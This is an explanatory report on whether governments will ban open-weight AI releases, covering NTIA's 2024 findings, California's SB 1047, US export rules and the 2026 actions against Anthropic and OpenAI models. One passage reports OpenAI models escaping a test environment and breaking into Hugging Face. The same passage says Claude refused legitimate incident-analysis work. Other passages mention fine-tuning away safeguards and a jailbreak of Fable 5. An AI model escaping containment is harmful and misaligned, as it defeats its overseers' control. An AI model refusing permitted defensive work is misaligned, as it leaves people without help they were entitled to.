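# Will governments ban the release of open-weight AI models? The cases so far and the signals to watch

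## What a ban on open-weight release would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and change. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese. Governments in the United States, China and the European Union have considered limiting such releases or acquired the power to do so. The possible measures range from requiring companies to disclose which model they run to prohibiting developers from publishing weights at all. Journalists have called most of these measures bans, so the answer to whether governments will ban open-weight models depends on which measure is meant.

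### Weights, and how much of a model developers publish

A language model consists of a fairly small program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes weights as the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". Producing them takes a long and expensive training run, but anyone who has the weights needs only the program and enough computing power to run the model.

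Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are closed models. Their developers keep the weights private, and everyone else uses the models through an app or a paid interface for programmers (an API). CNN's August 2026 explainer *Open vs. closed* points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor misuse and keeps complete control over the product. The developer of an open-weight model gives up both when it posts the weights.

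In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-source rather than open-weight only if its developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can rebuild the model from scratch. One of his examples is the Allen Institute's OLMo. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two categories, since Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. Few developers publish all their data and code along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source software, and found that none supplied the account of training data that the definition requires.

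Journalists and officials often blur the terms "open-weight" and "open-source". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls both kinds of model "open models". The difference is large for someone who wants to reproduce a model but small for a regulator, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter it. Licences do little to change this. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

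Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models: Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax. The French company Mistral also publishes open-weight models. American publishers include Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which released gpt-oss in August 2025, and start-ups such as Reflection and Poolside are trying to join them. Open-weight models trail the frontier, the most capable models available at a given time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. American firms still use open-weight models heavily, partly because American closed models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which providers charge. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites House figures for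 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. Open-weight models received 60 percent of American token requests there in August 2026, and most of those went to Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes the whole 60 percent to Chinese models, so their exact share is uncertain. OpenRouter's records also exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

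### One model's path to a product

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a convenient model to follow, because several of the companies that handled it have described what they did.

Moonshot trained the model and published the weights. Before publication, a government could order the developer to test the model, apply for a licence, or publish nothing. Such an order works only on developers within that government's reach. Beijing can give one to Moonshot and Washington can give one to Meta or Nvidia, but to limit a Chinese model, Washington has to act on someone who handles the model after the developer.

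Developers usually post their models on Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public repository for models. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there in mid-2025, and Lambert's timeline of key releases links to Moonshot's K2 and K3 on the site. A government could order Hugging Face to take a model down or to refuse uploads from a particular developer. The order would apply only to the site, so people who already had copies could keep them and post them elsewhere.

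A government could also forbid cloud providers to offer an open-weight model and leave the download untouched. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, used Kimi K2.5 through a provider called Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anysphere retrained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Fireworks AI ran the model during those attempts, across three or four clusters of machines around the world, and advertises that this spared Anysphere from building such a system itself. Fireworks AI has an interest in saying so, but its account suggests that a ban on cloud hosting would matter, because many companies that can download a large model would struggle to run it alone.

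A measure that keeps downloading legal but makes hosting or business use impractical is a de facto ban. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the same phrase for American tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

Anysphere released its retrained model as Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi at launch, then confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Anysphere vice-president Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final one. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* puts Cursor's own share at 85 percent. Composer 2.5 runs only inside Cursor, with no public API and no copy on Hugging Face, so a closed American product is now built on weights that a Chinese company released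 openly.

At this last step a government could forbid the company to build on Chinese weights, require it to name them, or refuse to buy the product. Whoever drafts the rule must also decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one. Composer 2 would pass a threshold set at half the computing but not a rule based on origin. Anysphere may drop Chinese models even though no law requires it to. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reports that the company has told two House committees it plans to explore phasing them out "because of geopolitical risk".

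### No recall, and freedom to modify

The dispute over open weights turns on two properties. Nobody can recall a published model, and anyone who has it can change it.

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) draw a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese companies whose telephone network equipment Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model is harder to remove than a radio on a mast because, as the committees' chairmen write, it can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

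The timing of a restriction therefore matters as much as its severity. An order issued before publication can keep a model out of circulation, but a later one can deter only people who obey the law and the companies that serve them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For Kimi K2.5, the obvious candidates are the hosting site and the cloud provider.

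Open-weight models also appeal to people because a release is permanent, so no company can switch off a downloaded copy or raise its price. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even with no signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

The freedom to modify a model also has both benefits and risks. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

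Defenders of open weights answer that safeguards obstruct honest users as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Brookings commentary recounts that when Hugging Face's staff investigated, Claude refused much of the work because its guardrails didn't distinguish analyzing an attack from carrying one out, so the staff used a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he is not opposed to open-weight models but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, CNN reported. One incident can't settle that question, but it does show why a rule applied at publication can't easily separate the two groups. Removing a model's refusals is much the same operation whether the aim is to attack a bank or defend one, and it happens after release, on somebody else's computer.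 A regulator would want to know the marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open-weight release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

### Six degrees of restriction

The measures that governments have taken or discussed fall into six degrees.

| Degree | What the rule does | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty to test or disclose | Requires tests before release, or disclosure of which model a company uses; release and use stay lawful | Developers or business users |
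| 2. Ban on government use | Keeps a model out of public agencies and, in wider versions, out of work for them | Agencies and their contractors |
| 3. Blacklisting of named developers | Restricts dealings with particular companies | Anyone who trades with those companies |
| 4. Bar on hosting or business use | Stops sites and clouds from offering a model, or companies from running it | Hosting sites, cloud providers, businesses |
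| 5. Licence before publication | Requires permission to publish a model above a set level of capability or of computing used in training | Developers of the models above the threshold |
| 6. General prohibition | Forbids the publication of weights altogether | All developers |

There are already American examples of the lower degrees. Asianet Newsable describes a "name and shame" plan, reportedly under consideration in the Trump administration, that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. That would be degree 1. The administration's review of advanced models before release doesn't count, because it is voluntary and, as CNN reported in August, excludes open models. A Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October 2026 is an example of degree 2, because it bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese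 AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Blacklisting a developer need not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties to which American goods, software and technology may be sent only under licence. The list restricts what Americans send to Zhipu, but Zhipu still publishes weights and Americans still download them. A blacklist that barred Americans from receiving anything from a listed developer would be much more restrictive, so a forecast at degree 3 should specify whether the restriction applies to sending or receiving.

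A proposal can fall under two degrees. The House committees want Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, which is degree 2. They also want them out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which is partly degree 4 because private companies run much of that infrastructure.

Degree 5 resembles the tiered approach that Özcan and colleagues recommend, in which developers open a model only on credible evidence that its risks are manageable. China's draft export controls of October 2026 take a different approach but come close to degree 5. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that models officials deem "world-leading" could face restrictions on deployment abroad.

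The rules are numbered by how directly they restrain publication, but their practical effects can rank differently. A licence that applies only above a very high threshold might affect one or two models a year, while a bar on cloud hosting could remove all of a country's models from business use. Courts may also tolerate a rule about what agencies buy more readily than a rule about what people publish.

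### What a forecast has to specify

The press uses "ban" for everything from degree 2 to degree 6. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* is about government networks and critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson's "export ban" is a Chinese draft about what may leave China. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) refers to a general prohibition. A day later Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, used the word more broadly still, accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good".

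A forecast can't be judged unless it names the degree of the ban, the country, the models covered and the date. The question "Will the United States ban Chinese open-weight models in 2026?" doesn't specify the degree or whether a ban on one developer's models would count. On 6 August, CNN reported that officials said no ban was in the works. The DeepSeek order became public in October. A forecaster who had predicted a ban could claim to have been right if they meant degree 2 and counted a single developer, but not if they meant a bar on business use, which had not happened by early December.

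Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so a rule in Beijing could take more away from American users than a rule in Washington. The effect also depends on which models the rule covers, because they vary widely in size. Among the ten text generators that people downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. A rule for the largest would not affect most of the models that hobbyists and small firms use.

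A forecaster also has to distinguish bans from companies' own decisions. By November 2026 Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while the Chinese export rule was still a draft. That change would show up in a count of open releases, but it would not count as a ban unless the forecasting question's author had decided beforehand that government pressure is enough.

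## Three early American decisions not to restrict, 2024 to January 2025

Between July 2024 and January 2025, American officials decided three times against limiting the publication of weights. A Commerce Department agency advised the president not to restrict published models. California's governor vetoed a bill that open-weight developers regarded as in effect a ban. The Commerce Department's export office then required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. Both Commerce Department bodies said they were judging the models that existed at the time, and both left open the possibility of deciding differently later.

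### The NTIA report of July 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce secretary to consult the public about powerful models with downloadable weights and to recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, did the work. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its findings that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

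The executive order had defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many kinds of task, and performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security. The order's examples were helping non-experts build weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. NTIA used a minimum of 10 billion parameters but admitted that this was a poor threshold. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. People were also making sexual abuse images with models far below that minimum.

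To decide which dangers mattered, NTIA asked about marginal risk. A harm counted toward a case for restriction only if it met three conditions:

- Published weights made the harm greater than closed models of the same class did.
- These large models made it greater than smaller models or other technology, such as a search engine, already did.
- Future releases would add to the harm that people could already do with the open-weight models in circulation.

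Nobody can recall a published model, so the value of a restriction depends on what the next release would add to what is already available. NTIA also warned against using this comparison to justify publishing an unsafe model just because another one exists.

By this test, the evidence of added risk was thin. NTIA found that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than a person could get from the internet. Someone with a design for an agent would still need laboratory skill and equipment to make it. On hacking, NTIA noted that attackers could already download capable tools such as Metasploit for free. It thought the most significant added risk in the near term might be open-weight models helping with phishing and similar deception.

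NTIA described a flaw in the test. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they learn little about the next one. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability was out. A government that applied the test strictly would tend to permit each release because it could not yet measure the new model's risk, and by the time it could, it would be too late to undo that risk.

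NTIA weighed three policies, including restriction, which could mean a ban on publishing weights, an export control, government approval before release, or a staged release that gradually widened access. Restriction might keep models trained on biological data away from attackers and stop rival countries from building on American work. But outside researchers would no longer be able to inspect advanced models, and investment and talent might move abroad. If other countries kept publishing weights, the danger would remain whatever the United States did. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

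At the other extreme, the government could accept openness or promote it with subsidies or purchasing rules. That would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would leave officials less able to understand new risks or respond to them. Monitoring was the middle option, and it would give the government time to hire experts and build tests. But it would also cost public money and burden small companies with reporting, and the disclosures might expose trade secrets.

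NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It added that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to settle the question. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restriction to "currently available systems".

NTIA found the evidence inconclusive, so its recommendation depended on which side had to prove its case. It put the burden on those who wanted restrictions. It wrote that limits on access to models should require significant evidence of risk, and that the government should consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. An official who put the burden on developers could have recommended requiring a licence on the same evidence.

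### What should have triggered a rethink

Under the recommended monitoring, the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold was crossed. For each danger, it would keep a file listing the indicators to watch, the level at which each became alarming, and the possible responses.

NTIA expected open-weight models to reach the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years, so it wanted the government to test the closed ones as an early warning and keep measuring the gap. It called the gap the "policymaking runway", since a restriction works best before any open-weight model has the capability in question. The gap has become short. Raschka put it at 93 days in December 2026, about a third of the nine months that NTIA's inquiry took from the executive order to the report.

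An appendix worked through one example in which AI helps a domestic attacker make a weapon. The response depended on how much training the attacker would still need and how easily they could buy the materials.

| Source of the materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or holder of a relevant bachelor's degree | Holder of a relevant master's degree | Holder of a relevant doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
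| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
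| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" here means restricting both the weights of certain open models and access to certain closed ones. "Materials" means controlling the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security checks on customers who retrain closed models through a paid interface.

A limit on models is among the options in 11 of the 16 cells. It is the only option in two, where the law already regulates the materials heavily but a person with little training could make the weapon. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration of method and did not propose these thresholds as policy. Still, if a credible test found that a model let a hobbyist make such a weapon, restricting its weights would be a standard response available to an administration that followed NTIA's reasoning.

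### Whether the government built the monitoring

NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It hoped the US AI Safety Institute, which planned to test leading models before and after release, would help. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order, but the institute continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since published tests of Chinese open-weight models, so part of the evidence-gathering is in place.

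No agency appears to have published the files NTIA described, which would set thresholds in advance and specify a response to each. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but did not plan to release the text. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the framework apparently left out open-weight models.

That omission is consistent with one half of NTIA's plan, which was to test closed models to learn what open-weight models would soon be able to do. The plan also needed someone to decide what to do about the next open release after a worrying result, and no public document assigns that job. A restriction is therefore more likely to follow a highly visible incident or a political campaign than a scheduled review of indicators.

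### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was reading its comments, California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 1047, which included penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024. Fortune (2024) described it as the first American measure that would require companies building large models to test them for safety. The March version also covered companies that supplied the computing power for training and would have created a state body to oversee developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Legislators later dropped that body from the bill.

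The final bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) if that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. These thresholds were high for the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open-weight models of that summer, would have fallen below both training thresholds. It took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and nearly $60 million of computing to train, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong.

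The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model, and to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state attorney general could have sued over violations that caused harm or imminently threatened it, and sought a penalty for a first violation of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

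The bill did not prohibit publishing weights, but open-weight developers called it a threat because two of its duties were much harder to meet for a model that anyone could download than for one kept on a company's servers. The first was to be able to shut the model down, which a developer cannot do to a copy somebody else has downloaded. The second was to prevent critical harm, even from modified versions, although a developer cannot foresee what people will do to the model. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and that it relied on standards that did not exist, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) reported. If no lawyer could advise a company that publication was safe, the company would stop publishing, and the bill would have the same effect as a ban.

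Wiener amended the text repeatedly, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. The final definition of a shutdown covered only training and the copies and derivatives the developer controlled, so a company no longer had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. The August changes also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care, and moved responsibility for a retrained model to whoever had spent more than $10 million retraining it.

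The amendments dealt with the shutdown problem better than with liability. A modification that cost less than $10 million still counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the derivative would not enable a critical harm. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less, a few thousand dollars by the House committees' estimate, so the company that had published the weights remained responsible for the cheap modification that worried critics most.

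Supporters could fairly reply that reasonable care meant doing what a careful developer would have done, not providing a guarantee. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which resembles NTIA's comparison with search engines. A developer whose model added little to existing dangers would therefore have had a good defence. The real dispute was over a future model that could substantially help an attacker once someone had removed its refusals. It is hard to see how a careful developer could have published that model under SB 1047, and preventing such a release was part of the bill's purpose. The bill would have worked like a licence above a threshold (degree 5), except that developers would have judged their own models first and a court might have judged them afterwards.

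The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said the bill singled out models by size and cost, ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and might give the public false confidence while smaller models did equal damage. That reasoning offers open-weight developers little protection, because it would be consistent with a later law that covered smaller models or restricted particular uses.

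Of the three decisions, this one came closest to a restriction. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins before one official vetoed it. Those margins are a reason to be wary of treating the veto as proof that such a rule is politically unacceptable in the United States.

The laws that followed were milder. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release one and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no shutdown duty and does not hold developers responsible for what others do to a published model. It does cover open-weight models, because its definition of deployment includes making a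 model available for others to modify or copy. A company that releases the weights of a model above the threshold must therefore publish the same transparency report as one that sells access to its model.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have recreated the main problem with SB 1047 for open-weight developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the prohibition was removed. Both states ended up requiring only disclosure (degree 1), although their legislatures had first approved duties that could have blocked a release.

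### The export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on advanced chips and AI models. The bureau warned that better models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. It required licences to export the weights of certain closed models but did not restrict published weights.

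The rule added an entry, 4E091, to the list of controlled goods and technology for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls it the first American export control on AI models. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The bureau would normally grant licences for a group of close allies and refuse them for everyone else.

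The rule also applied to foreign companies. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the bureau claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips under its export controls, which would have exempted few closed models. A foreign company could therefore have needed US permission to move its own closed weights from one country to another, while an American company could have posted the weights of a stronger model online without permission.

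The bureau had a legal reason for this, because American export rules generally do not cover published material. It also gave a policy reason, judging that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". I took this quotation second-hand from *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which is a weak source. LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against machine-written work, and its account of one technical limit differs from ArentFox Schiff's. The judgement is consistent with the exemption that both law firms describe, and the word "currently" leaves room for a change of policy, as NTIA's advice did.

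The exemption also determined which closed models needed a licence. ArentFox Schiff explains that the rule did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if its training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations and at least as many as the most heavily trained open-weight model. That model was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was 10²⁶. If a developer had then published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer have needed a licence.

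The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. By that reasoning, each strong open release shrinks the set of closed models worth controlling. Neither law firm mentions any condition on the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese laboratory could apparently have freed American closed models from the rule by publishing a larger one. A government that wants to control closed weights can accept that its controls will cover fewer models, or it can try to stop the open releases.

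The export rule set a similar limit for models built on published weights, controlling them only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of *P*, whichever was higher. The percentage set the limit when *P* was above 10²⁶. For *P* = 3 × 10²⁶, a company could have added up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, without needing a licence to export the result.

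All these calculations used computing as a stand-in for ability, and Gibson Dunn quotes the bureau calling it a "reasonable proxy". DeepSeek had already shown the weakness of that assumption with V3, a model it published in December 2024 that approached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 on several benchmarks. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, which counts six operations per active parameter for each token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bureau's threshold. An open-weight model trained with so little computing would have had no effect on *P*, however capable it was, and closed models that were no better could still have needed a licence. NTIA had warned six months earlier that advances in algorithms would make any such number obsolete.

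### Withdrawal, and support for open weights

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the export rule, but on 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the requirements, promised a formal notice, and said that a replacement would follow. The control on closed weights lapsed in practice, so the exemption for open weights no longer had any effect.

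Two of the law firms had expected more continuity. Gibson Dunn told clients in January 2025 that enough of the rule would probably survive to justify preparing for it, because the rivalry with China that motivated it had not changed. ArentFox Schiff doubted that the bureau would reverse course on AI exports soon, given the number of China hawks in the incoming administration. Both described the politics accurately, but their predictions proved wrong within four months. The administration dropped controls on models despite its hostility to China, so such hostility by itself is a poor guide to what an administration will do about weights.

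In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that start-ups could use such models without depending on a single supplier, and that businesses and agencies with sensitive data could run them privately. It also argued that open models had geostrategic value, because American ones might become the standard that the rest of the world builds on. The plan proposed better access to computing for researchers and an effort to help smaller businesses adopt open models, led by NTIA, which a year earlier had chosen to monitor open models rather than actively promote them.

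The geostrategic argument applies only to American models. The same plan directed CAISI to look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries, and to study whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line. An administration could therefore restrict Chinese weights and still claim to be following its policy of supporting open weights.

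## The 2026 American limits on closed models, and the exemption for open ones

In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the first American export control on AI models. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two most powerful models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers. All three models are closed. Officials then wrote a regular procedure for reviewing advanced models and left out open-weight ones.

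| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis claimed | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on testing advanced models before release | The president's general authority over agencies | Yes |
| 12 June | Letter requiring Anthropic to get export licences for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export-control statute and regulations | No |
| 26 June | Preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies | None made public | Formally yes |
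| 4 August | Review framework for closed frontier models | The June order | Formally yes |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | None | Yes |

### The order Trump scrapped and the one he signed

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, and strictly limited who could use it. The warning sped up the administration's work on AI security, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-assisted attacks could badly damage the banking system, Mint reported, and a White House team spent months negotiating an executive order on oversight. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

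Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. David Sacks, his AI adviser, talked him out of it in a last-minute call, which surprised Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, PBS reported.

On 2 June he signed a weaker version without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted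 partners.

Sacks had also secured a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing AI models. A White House official later described the clause as a bar on licensing, but it only prevents agencies from treating the order as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves whatever authority they already have by law. The Commerce Department already had authority under export-control law, and used it ten days later.

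The order did not distinguish between open and closed models. An open-weight model with sufficient hacking ability would have met the order's definition of a covered frontier model, so the exemption came from the officials who carried it out.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Then another company told the administration that it had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026).

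That day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so by the end of the night it had switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described only a narrow technique, and only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business'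 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked who did the analysis. He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model has to be before the government acts.

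Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. He cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

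Mayer Brown considers both uses unprecedented. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The bureau had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who receives a model's weights probably sees the underlying technology, whereas someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply does not. The legal theory therefore fits weights better than it fits access to a closed model. But the exemption for published material also fits a model on Hugging Face better than one on Anthropic's servers, so the Anthropic letter doesn't establish that the department could stop a developer from posting weights.

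It does show how quickly the department can act. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

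### GPT-5.6 and the force of a voluntary request

OpenAI accepted its limit without a published legal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The request came after the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

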